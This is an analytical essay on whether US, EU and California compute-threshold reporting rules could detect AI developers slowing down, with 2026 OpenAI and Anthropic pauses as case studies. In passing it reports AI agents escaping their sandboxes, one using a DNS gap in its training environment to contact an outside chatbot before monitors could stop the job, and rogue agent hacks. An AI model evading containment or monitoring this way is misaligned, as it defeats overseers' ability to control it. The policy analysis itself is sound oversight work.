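By August, legislators had doubts about the law as a whole. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the hearing on the Hugging Face attack that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. Outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework and a transparency report, but not whether it has sent Cal OES its quarterly summaries, and there is no public register of who has filed.

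Attorney General Rob Bonta has been building his capacity to enforce AI laws, and Reuters reported in February that he was setting up an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). After the Hugging Face attack, his office opened a formal investigation of OpenAI and served a subpoena in late September, while continuing to monitor the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

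California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had misled the public about how unsafe its products were (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing aggressively despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. It adds that OpenAI had recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

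The alleged conduct resembles what SB 53 prohibits, namely misleading statements about risk and failure to follow a framework. But the complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition law and a nuisance statute instead. One likely reason is that the state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, while SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty. If so, a developer that broke a pledge to slow down might also be sued under these older laws, and a judge could perhaps order it to stop a training run.

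The investigation also shows how hard it is to get information from an unwilling company. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state was asking about break-ins that had already made international news. An official who suspected that a training run had begun six weeks early would have much less to go on, because no filing under SB 53 would have recorded the planned start date unless the developer had put it in its framework.

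## Frontier models trained below the reporting thresholds

The 2023 executive order and California's law share a threshold of 10^26 operations. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year were trained with less compute than that. In the article that presented the company's loss curve, Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that many used "considerably less" than 10^26 operations. He also wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years.

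The public learned this from a blog post, not a filing. California doesn't require developers to report compute, and the EU's technical files, which do include it, are confidential.

The statement doesn't name the models or give the total training compute for any of them. "Most" could be true just because Anthropic released several small models, so it is more informative that some of the models below the threshold advanced the frontier. The statement also covers only released models, and the company could have trained an unreleased one with far more compute.

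Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed this on X. Otherwise, the figure might have reflected only a small pretraining run and left out a large amount of later training. California and the EU also count both pretraining and later training, so Anthropic's figure is roughly the one their laws use.

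### Which Claude models probably exceeded 10^26

Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute on the forum LessWrong, replied to backslashN that he thinks the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, having used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov guessed that Opus 5.5 probably did too, that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less, and that Opus 5.0 possibly used less.

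These guesses call for caution, because Nesov previously estimated that training the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. Part of the error may come from assuming that Anthropic trained them with 8-bit numbers. Nesov now thinks it used 16-bit numbers, which are longer and more precise. Older Nvidia chips perform about half as many 16-bit operations per second, so this change halves the count for the same hardware. Nesov also halved the hardware estimate, from the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 25,000. Together, the two corrections reduce the estimate to 7.5 × 10^25.

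California's definition counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so the choice between them can decide whether the law applies. In the time a training run on older chips takes to perform 8 × 10^25 operations with 16-bit numbers, the same chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 with 8-bit numbers. On Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, which Nesov estimates are 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, the 8-bit run would reach 3.5 × 10^26. On either kind of chip, only the 8-bit run would produce a frontier model as the law defines it.

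### Duties on a model and duties on a company

Some duties depend on how much compute went into a model, while others apply to a company because of something else it has trained or owns. The table shows how these duties apply to a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations and sold in both California and the EU by a developer with enough revenue to count as large under California's law.

| | Developer has trained another model above 10^26 | Developer has never started a run that large |
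|---|---|---|
| 2023 order (revoked) | No report on this model, but reports on the larger one and on big clusters | Reports on big clusters only |
| California | No transparency report on this model, but a safety framework and the other company duties | No duties |
| EU | Notice, technical file and safety duties | Notice, technical file and safety duties |

California's definition of a frontier developer, which the California Department of Technology reproduces on its website, sets no time limit on that status. If Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable, Anthropic would remain a frontier developer even if it never trained another model above 10^26.

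A company that cancels its first large training run might no longer count as a frontier developer. The definition requires that the developer has used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. If a start-up plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations and abandons it at 9 × 10^25, it has not crossed the threshold and no longer intends to. It could therefore argue that cancelling the run ended its duty to report.

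Even when California's law clearly covers a company, most of the company's duties concern its frontier models. The framework and the quarterly summaries of internal use have to address catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of what a frontier model might contribute to. A developer could therefore use a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations to automate much of its research without having to include it in a summary.

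This affects how a developer should word a pledge to slow down. If its framework promises to wait 14 days before using any new "frontier model" for AI research, and the term has its statutory meaning, researchers can start using a model just below the threshold on the first day. The developer could instead promise to wait before using any model that outperforms its current best one. That would cover more models, but the developer would have to explain how the wait reduces catastrophic risk, since the law defines that risk by reference to larger models.

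The proposed US rule would have left a similar gap in its reports on training runs, but a developer would still have had to notify the government when it acquired a large enough cluster. That notice would have allowed officials to ask questions, including about smaller runs. They could have learned a good deal about a developer whose models all stayed below 10^26, provided it had recently bought or built a large cluster.

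The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations covers a model trained with 5 × 10^25, whatever else the company has trained. Nesov's revised figure for the Opus 4 models is also well above that threshold. Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The EU can therefore respond to an efficient model trained with less compute, but only after someone at the Commission has noticed it.

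### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much compute newer methods need to reach the same result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019 developers could match the image-recognition performance of AlexNet, an influential 2012 system, with 44 times fewer operations. Efficiency had doubled about every 16 months, or grown about 1.7-fold a year. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period, and the two gains multiply.

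Language models are harder to compare because their developers keep replacing the tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined many tests into one scale to compare models that had no test in common. It estimated that efficiency was growing about sixfold a year, which is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

An outside estimate like this one relies on estimates of how much compute developers used. If those compute estimates were too high for recent models, as Kaplan says they typically were for Claude, and more accurate for older ones, efficiency has grown faster than sixfold. Tom Davidson, who researches how AI might speed up its own development, mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year inside AI companies.

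The rate also depends on how a company measures it, because many new methods help large training runs more than small ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). Davidson gives an example with invented numbers in which mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text, improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in a run of 10^25.

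Davidson then imagines a company that trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 operations and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. The company calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so it reports a gain of about threefold. If it instead tests the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match the result, a gain of only 2.5-fold. The difference is small here because the two runs are close in size. It could be much larger for a developer that tried to reproduce a result with a hundredth of the compute.

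Effective compute combines the two sources of progress in one number:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year

Suppose a developer trains its best model one year with 10^26 operations and the next year's with half as many, 5 × 10^25. If efficiency has grown sixfold in that time, matching the new model with the old methods would take 3 × 10^26 operations, so the developer's effective compute has tripled.

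With the original amount of compute, the new model would have reached 6 × 10^26. At a sixfold improvement a year, efficiency doubles in about 4.6 months, so halving the compute still sets the developer back by about that long. To keep effective compute constant over a year, the developer would have to cut its training compute by five sixths.

The same arithmetic determines how long a fixed threshold covers a given level of capability. A result that needs 10^26 operations today needs about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. It falls below the EU's threshold after about 15 months. These results depend heavily on the rate:

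| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute after a year if the developer halves its compute | Compute for today's 10^26 result after one year | After two years | Time until it needs only 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 0.85 times as much | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 52 months |
| 3-fold | 1.5 times as much | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 3 times as much | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
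| 10-fold | 5 times as much | 10^25 | 10^24 | 12 months |

At the rate Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition, a developer that halved its compute would go backwards, but at any rate above twofold a year it would keep advancing. The figures for sixfold and tenfold gains probably somewhat overstate the progress of a developer that is shrinking its runs, because the gains depend on scale, as Davidson describes.

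### Reading a drop in reported compute

An official at the AI Office might see from a developer's technical files that its latest model took half as much compute to train as the one before. The latest model was perhaps cheaper to make, but this does not necessarily mean that the developer has slowed. The developer may have found better methods, distilled the model from a larger one that it has not released, or moved its chips to experiments that the file leaves out.

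A reported drop of this size is therefore weak evidence that a developer has slowed. If 50% of developers that have slowed would report one, and 30% of those that have not, the likelihood ratio is about 1.7. An official who started with a 20% probability that the developer had slowed would then move to 29%.

A much larger drop would be more convincing, if the files covered the company's largest model. With efficiency growing sixfold a year, effective compute falls only if actual compute drops to less than a sixth of its earlier level within the year. Given the EU's 30% tolerance, the official could be sure of such a drop only if the reported figure fell to about an eleventh of its earlier level. The official would also need to know how fast the developer's own efficiency was growing, which none of the three sets of rules requires it to report.

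An increase in compute is easier to interpret. Training rarely becomes less efficient, so a real increase in compute almost always means an increase in effective compute. If a company said it had stopped making its models more capable but reported using three times as much compute for its latest model as for the previous one, an official would have good reason to doubt the claim. The filings are therefore more useful for challenging a claim to have slowed than for confirming one. However, a developer whose compute had increased could still truthfully say that its effective compute had grown more slowly than before.

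### Whether the law should rely on compute

Almost two years before Anthropic's statement, Caputo argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that most governments were basing their AI laws on the doubtful assumption that companies make better models by scaling up pretraining. Caputo saw growing evidence that this approach was reaching its limits and that companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. It now seems less certain that pretraining is reaching its limits, since OpenAI's pretraining loss improved much faster in 2026 than in the years before. But Caputo's doubts about the thresholds have held up well, partly because pretraining itself became more efficient.

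Governor Newsom raised a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, saying that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security" (quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). The following year he nevertheless signed SB 53, which has a compute threshold. Legislators had narrowed the bill to exclude every foundation model below that threshold, according to the California Assembly's analysis.

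Compute thresholds still have practical advantages. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the state's review of the law's definitions must weigh simplicity, early certainty for companies, and verification by outsiders. A compute threshold is simple, and a developer can apply it before training, when it reserves the chips. A developer can't run a capability test until the model exists, and by then it may already be using the model.

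Compute is harder for outsiders to verify, as Anthropic's statement shows. Nesov, who follows the subject closely, still put several models on the wrong side of the threshold. A threshold that outsiders can't check without the developer's help needs to come with a duty to disclose compute, which California's law doesn't impose.

The largest runs will probably stay above the thresholds. Better methods let developers make the same model with less compute, but developers can also combine those methods with more compute to make a better model. Nesov guesses that the pretraining run Anthropic postponed to January 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, 15 times California's threshold. These runs matter most for judging whether the leading companies have slowed, so a rule that required notice of them would still be useful.

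Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though he credits algorithms with most of the recent progress. The two claims are compatible because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. Similarly, *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress and lists compute for experiments as one driver of algorithmic progress. But this supports tracking a company's total compute, as the 2023 order's cluster reports partly did, more than it supports counting the operations used to train a finished model, which leaves out most experiments.

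The same issue arises for international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large clusters. The commenter backslashN thinks Anthropic's disclosure is bad news for such plans, because a group with unmonitored chips might soon be able to train a dangerous model. Another commenter infers that covert projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26, which is somewhat reassuring. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, matching it a year later would take only about 1.7 × 10^25.

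The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) raised the opposite problem, suggesting that cheaper computing and continued investment could push more models over the threshold and bring in developers the law was never meant to cover. Both problems can occur at once because a threshold can serve two conflicting purposes. It has to fall as methods improve if the aim is to cover every model above some level of danger, but it may have to rise with the size of the leading companies' training runs if the aim is to cover only those few companies.

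California cannot quickly raise or lower its threshold. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the bill covered, but legislators replaced this with yearly recommendations from the California Department of Technology. The first are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The EU can adapt more easily because Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold without a new law and lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so.

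Some Californian officials want to do more than change the reporting threshold. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents recommendations for mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill AB 1, introduced on 7 December, would lower the threshold to 10^25 operations and place outside evaluators inside companies (Mowshowitz, *RTFB*, 2026).

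The lower threshold would bring California into line with the EU and cover most of the models that now fall between their two thresholds. But if the compute needed for a given result keeps falling sixfold a year, developers could match today's 10^26 results below the new threshold in only about 15 months. The evaluators could be more useful for tracking a company's pace, because they would work inside the developer and could also see the smaller runs and experiments that no threshold covers.

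## Two slowdowns announced in 2026, tested against the rules

OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in the second half of 2026 that they had held back some of their work on new models. EU and California rules applied to both companies at the time. The proposed US rule never took effect, but its text is detailed enough to show what they would have filed under it.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI first stopped some research after the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it quickly paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

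On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, with no date for a restart, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Many other Astra jobs had to wait until staff moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety work. OpenAI did not announce a pause in pretraining.

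A second pause began on 20 September, after another escape. An agent working on a training task found a gap in its training environment's DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, while it investigated the cause and added two independent layers of blocking.

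Security failures prompted both pauses, and neither stopped the whole company. But OpenAI wrote in August that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Some of the effects will last, since OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the model use being monitored.

Short pauses may also become routine. Under the new procedures that Fortune (2026) described, staff who can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes must pause the run or evaluation. A filing that recorded a pause but not its length would therefore mean little.

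### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

In August, Anthropic took the opposite position. Citing a 186-page risk report, it argued that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). By 2 September, it had paused some training after hacks by rogue agents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

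The larger announcement came on 30 November, when Anthropic said it would delay its next pretraining run. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (the running of trained models) to safety projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

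Anthropic's third measure was a promise to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) quotes the promise in full and calls it hopelessly inadequate.

The wording leaves Anthropic to judge whether a model advances the frontier and when its training ended. The end of training can be hard to identify because a developer may continue reinforcement learning long after it has a usable model. Safety research with the new model can begin at once, so anyone checking the promise would need to know what each project was for.

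Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". This suggests that the company had not yet written all of them into its safety framework, which matters in California.

### What the US rule would have recorded

Anthropic hasn't published exact dates, so 20 November 2026 is assumed here as the planned start and 1 January 2027 as the new one. If Nesov's guess of 1.5 × 10^27 operations is roughly right, the run is well above the US reporting threshold. The notice due on 15 October would have covered plans for the six months to 15 April. Both start dates fall in that period, and a notice did not have to include start dates. Anthropic would have listed one planned run in either case, so the notice could have been identical with or without the delay.

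The same is true of most start dates. A notice sent on day T, with a window of W days, includes a run that the developer plans to start on day s if

T < s ≤ T + W

If the developer postpones the run by d days, the notice stays the same as long as the new date still falls within the window (s + d ≤ T + W). The window from 15 October to 15 April is 182 days long, so the 42-day delay would not change the notice for any run originally planned for the first 140 days, up to 4 March, which is 77% of the window. Anthropic would have had to postpone a run planned for 20 November by more than 146 days, almost five months, to remove it from the October notice.

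The next notice, due on 15 January, would have covered October to December and plans up to 15 July. It could have revealed more if Anthropic had listed past activity and plans separately.

| What the developer did | Notice of 15 October | Notice of 15 January |
|---|---|---|
| Planned to start on 20 November and did so | One planned run | One run begun in the past quarter |
| Planned to start on 20 November but moved to 1 January | One planned run | One run, not begun by 31 December |
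| Always planned to start on 1 January | One planned run | One run, not begun by 31 December |

Officials could have learned that no large run had begun by the end of the year, but not whether Anthropic had postponed a run or had always planned it for January.

To find the delay, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have had to ask for the start date. If it had sent its questions on 15 October, Anthropic's answers would have been due on 14 November, six days before the planned start. Answers to a second set of questions, sent on 15 January, would have been due on 14 February. Comparing the two sets would have shown that the start had moved from November to January, but by then the run would have been going for six weeks. If Anthropic had decided on the delay before it sent its first answers, it could have given the January date both times, and the Bureau would have needed to ask whether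 the date had ever changed.

OpenAI's pauses would have been no easier to find. The August pause and nearly all of the September one fell in the quarter that the October notice covered, and a run that stops for 11 days is still one run. The indefinite hold on a large reinforcement learning run could have left a clearer trace than a six-week delay. If that run was above the threshold and counted as a separate run, OpenAI might have listed it in July and then dropped it in October because it no longer had a date.

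The executive order alone would have produced even less, since it led to only one survey, in January 2024. But it covered the digital security around training, so officials could have asked OpenAI about its redesigned research clusters, and a full answer would probably have mentioned the pauses. Anthropic's 14-day wait concerns internal use, which the proposed rule did not count as an applicable activity.

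### What the EU receives

Anthropic's notice to the European Commission and its later technical file could be the same whether the run began in November or January, because neither has to include a start date.

A pause in the middle of a run can leave more of a trace. In the earlier EU example, model B trained for 80 days on 100,000 chips, or 8 × 10^6 hardware days. A 14-day pause would have lengthened the run to 94 days, which rounds to 90. If the developer counted only the time when chips were working, hardware days would stay the same, and an official who divided them by 90 would get about 89,000 chips instead of 100,000. The training time visible to national authorities would also move up a band, from one to three months to three to six.

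But the developer decides what period to count as training time, and could leave the pause out. Even if the pause were counted, an official who calculated 89,000 chips couldn't tell whether training had stopped for two weeks or a tenth of the chips had been broken throughout. OpenAI's pauses also affected several models and included evaluations, which the compute total leaves out, so no single file would show how much work the company had stopped.

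The companies' safety frameworks are more promising. A six-week delay would hardly change a forecast of when a developer will reach the next risk tier, but Anthropic had also decided it needed a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models. If it writes that standard into its framework, the AI Office can see what changed and why.

OpenAI may already have told the AI Office about its pauses, in reply to the Commission's November questions about changes in safety practices.

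### What California receives

California doesn't require developers to file anything when they postpone a run or pause. OpenAI probably would not have had to submit an incident report about the September escape, because a Cal OES official had already said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold, and an agent that sends questions to a chatbot does far less damage. If OpenAI assessed the risk from internal use after the escape, its confidential quarterly summary might mention the pause.

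It is also unclear which of OpenAI's documents would make such a pause legally binding. The company acted in August on evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers its legal duties and uses the law's compute thresholds. OpenAI says the two documents together set out its practices, but that the Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond legal requirements. It could argue that a pause under the Preparedness Framework was voluntary and that ending it early would break no law. The Attorney General could reply that the two documents together form the framework OpenAI must follow.

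Anthropic's 14-day wait will remain only a public promise unless the company adds it to its framework, which would make it binding. The ban on misleading statements probably covers the promise anyway, because Anthropic presents the wait as a first step towards preventing AI from improving itself without human control.

### The results compared

The table shows the answers to the five questions for each company under each set of rules. The US rows are filled in as if the proposed rule had been in force.

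| Rules and case | Which quantity? | One model or the company? | Before or after? | Who reads it? | Who checks it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, OpenAI's pauses | Runs above 10^26 operations, but no pauses | Company | Two weeks after the second pause ended | Bureau of Industry and Security | The Bureau could inspect, but planned no audits |
| US, Anthropic's delay | One planned run, whether in November or January | Company | Before either start date | Bureau of Industry and Security | The Bureau could inspect, but planned no audits |
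| EU, OpenAI's pauses | Training time, perhaps about two weeks longer | One model | By release, if the AI Office asks | AI Office, with less detail for national authorities | AI Office |
| EU, Anthropic's delay | Expected compute, the same for either date | One model | Probably before training | AI Office | AI Office |
| California, OpenAI's pauses | Steps taken to follow the framework | One model | At release | The public | Attorney General, relying largely on staff reports |
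| California, Anthropic's delay | No start date; the 14-day wait only if it is in the framework | Company | Up to 30 days after a change to the framework | The public | Attorney General, relying largely on staff reports |

The proposed US rule would have come closest on scope and timing, since its notices would have covered the whole company and its future plans. It fails on the quantity, but requiring planned start dates in each notice would have largely fixed that. A run whose planned start moved from 20 November to 1 January between two notices would then have been easy to spot.

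### If the announcement were false

A developer could also announce that it had moved its run from 20 November to 1 January, then start on 20 November anyway. Its October notice to the US government would be the same as that of a company that really had delayed, so the notice would be no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1).

The developer's January notice would be harder to fake. A run of 1.5 × 10^27 operations that lasts 100 days passes 10^26 in its first week and reaches 6.3 × 10^26 by the end of six weeks, so the developer could not pass it off as a small experiment. It would have to list a run from the past quarter or risk prosecution for a false filing. The US rule would therefore have been better at exposing a false claim of delay than at confirming a true one.

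In the EU, the false delay would produce the same notice and the same entry for training time. The release date is a limited check.

If a developer claims to have started a 100-day run on 1 January, releasing the model before 11 April would prove the claim false. But the developer could use the extra six weeks for testing, or keep the finished model for its own researchers, then release it on a date consistent with the claim.

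California would receive no filing that distinguished the honest developer from the dishonest one. But the dishonest one would probably have broken the ban on false statements, and an engineer who knew about the run could report it. Misleading investors about the next model could also expose Anthropic to lawsuits. Its shares began trading on 19 November after an offering that raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

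A company can also announce a real delay that barely slows its work. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and be about to spend the next weeks on their later training as part of its normal cycle. Another commenter replied that someone would blow the whistle if the company were using the delay as cover to race ahead. A whistleblower could expose a secret training run, but if the delay only filled a convenient gap in the schedule, staff would have no false statement to report. The company's filings would be accurate, and they would be the same as for a delay that slowed the company substantially.

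The best evidence against this suspicion is the announced transfer of more than 100 engineers away from the teams that advance frontier capabilities. Such a move is expensive, and many people inside the company would know if it hadn't happened. This evidence is outside the filings, because none of the three sets of rules requires a developer to report how many people work on what.

OpenAI's pauses do no better on the reverse test. A developer that claimed an 11-day pause but kept training would file the same October notice in the US as one that had stopped. In the EU, the developer that stopped might report a training time 11 days longer, but only if it counted the pause.

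### Putting the filings together

Combining filings helps only if at least some of them are informative on their own. Five filings that each have a likelihood ratio of 1 still have a combined ratio of 1. Most of the evidence about whether a developer has slowed has to come from public sources.

Release dates are the most obvious public evidence. Suppose a developer's major releases come 30 weeks apart on average, with a standard deviation of 8 weeks, and that a delay adds 6 weeks to the average. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the likelihood ratio for a gap of exactly 36 weeks is

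exp(6² ÷ (2 × 8²)) ≈ 1.3

A reader who thought there was a 20% chance of a delay would raise that to only 25%. If the company were much more regular, with a standard deviation of 3 weeks, the ratio would be about 7.4 and the reader would raise it to 65%. Frontier developers are unlikely to be that regular.

Benchmark scores are even weaker evidence of a delay this short. If a developer's best model gains 15 points a year on a capability index, losing six weeks of progress would lower its score by about 1.7 points. That shortfall would be too small to distinguish from the variation between releases. On Anthropic's index, Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored 3 points higher than 3.5, and 3.7 scored 7 points higher than 3.6.

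Two confidential filings could reveal more together than apart. The date of the EU notice gives some idea of when a company expected to train. If Anthropic had sent that notice on 20 October, and its January notice in the US showed no large run before 31 December, at least 72 days would have passed without one. If earlier runs had usually begun about a month after the EU notice, that gap would suggest a postponement.

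Officials could not easily have made this comparison, because the two notices would have gone confidentially to different governments. The US rule is no longer in force, so only the other government would now receive a notice.

### What a regulator could learn that a rival could not

A regulator's main advantage is that it can ask questions. Suppose a developer tells an official that it has delayed the start of its next run by six weeks. If 90% of developers that had delayed a run would give this answer, and 3% of those that hadn't would falsely claim a delay, the likelihood ratio is 30. The answer would raise the official's estimate of the probability of a delay from 20% to 88%. A rival that also started at 20%, but knew only that there was a 36-week gap between releases, would be at 25%.

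Early access under the June executive order could also give US officials a record of each new model's capabilities. Internet Governance Project (2026) describes this access as confidential, so rivals would not see the record.

Confidentiality rules prevent the rival from directly using what the regulator learns. A developer could publish its own answers, but the rival would have to trust that they matched the answers it gave the regulator.

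Rivals can still learn of a pause before officials who rely on routine filings. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported the September pause while it was under way. The US notice for that quarter would not have been due until two weeks after training resumed, and would not have mentioned the pause.

A few outsiders now have a closer view than either. OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it is letting Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work on site and talk to employees. They are assessing alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so they might notice a training pause, but they have no duty to report on the schedule.

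### How much progress the delay costs

Even with perfect proof of Anthropic's delay, we might learn little about how fast its models are improving. The AI Futures Project's estimate of two to three days, which Lifland reported, comes from a model of how AI speeds up AI research. The forecasters compare when capabilities arrive with and without a given policy. Two to three days is about 5–7% of the six weeks.

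A simple calculation, much cruder than the forecasters' model, shows how six weeks can shrink this much. If the next model would speed up research by a fraction g compared with the model already in use, having it 42 days late costs the company

42 × g ÷ (1 + g) days of research at the faster pace.

If the next model speeds up research by 5%, the loss is two days, and at 8% it is about three. If the model doubles the pace of research, the loss is 21 days. The loss therefore depends heavily on how much the next model speeds up research, and the same delay could matter more once AI does most of the research. The calculation leaves out the benefit of using the idle chips for something else, which would make the loss smaller.

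Some defenders of Anthropic's announcement object to the focus on the delay. RogerDearnaley, replying to StanislavKrym, argues that the company took several costly steps at once, including the staff moves and better protection for its weights. This is a fair objection to treating Lifland's figure of two to three days as the effect of all these steps, since it covers only the postponed run. If the engineers who moved were important to capability research, the total effect could be much larger, but nobody has published an estimate that includes them.

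The 14-day wait has a larger estimated effect because it applies to each new frontier model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the AI Futures Project's latest model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They say the delays aren't longer because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The 37-day result is roughly in line with Lifland's estimates that a 14-day wait would delay earlier milestones by two to four weeks.

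Amodei has argued that even an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not delay those capabilities that long. Dean and Larsen estimate that even a one-year delay would require a much deeper change, with capability research limited to 15% of a developer's compute from January 2027.

All of these figures come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If the model underestimates how much a large pretraining run contributes to progress, it will also underestimate how much postponing one slows progress. But even if the true value were several times higher than two to three days, it would still be far below six weeks.

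## Disclosures designed to show the pace: loss curves and compute accounts

No current rule requires developers to report how well their models have learned, or how they divide their chips between research and serving customers. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 and proposed limits based on it. The same month, Dean and Larsen proposed that developers publish audited accounts of their compute. A rival could learn more about a developer's pace from either disclosure than from the current filings, but each would leave out some of the ways a developer could keep up its speed.

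### What a loss curve measures

To calculate pretraining loss, a developer runs the model through a text it has not seen and records the probability the model gave to each token that came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the loss is 0.77.

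OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it keeps out of their training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). That drop means the geometric mean of the probabilities the models gave to the correct tokens rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects the next new capabilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which is a probability of about 50%.

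At its pre-2026 rate of decline, OpenAI's loss would take about 2.7 years to fall from 0.76 to 0.70. At the recent rate, which Cotra and Denain of METR found to be about seven times as fast, it would take less than five months.

A delay is easier to notice when the loss is falling quickly. At the recent rate, the loss falls by 0.018 in six weeks. At the earlier rate, it fell by only 0.0025, hardly more than the spread between three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, o1 and o3, all between 0.902 and 0.904). But OpenAI's chart plots each model by its release or evaluation date rather than the date pretraining ended. A developer that finished a model in June and released it in September would look three months slower than it was.

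The chart includes one model that OpenAI had not released, which is more than the public learns from any filing in California or the EU.

### When loss and capability diverge

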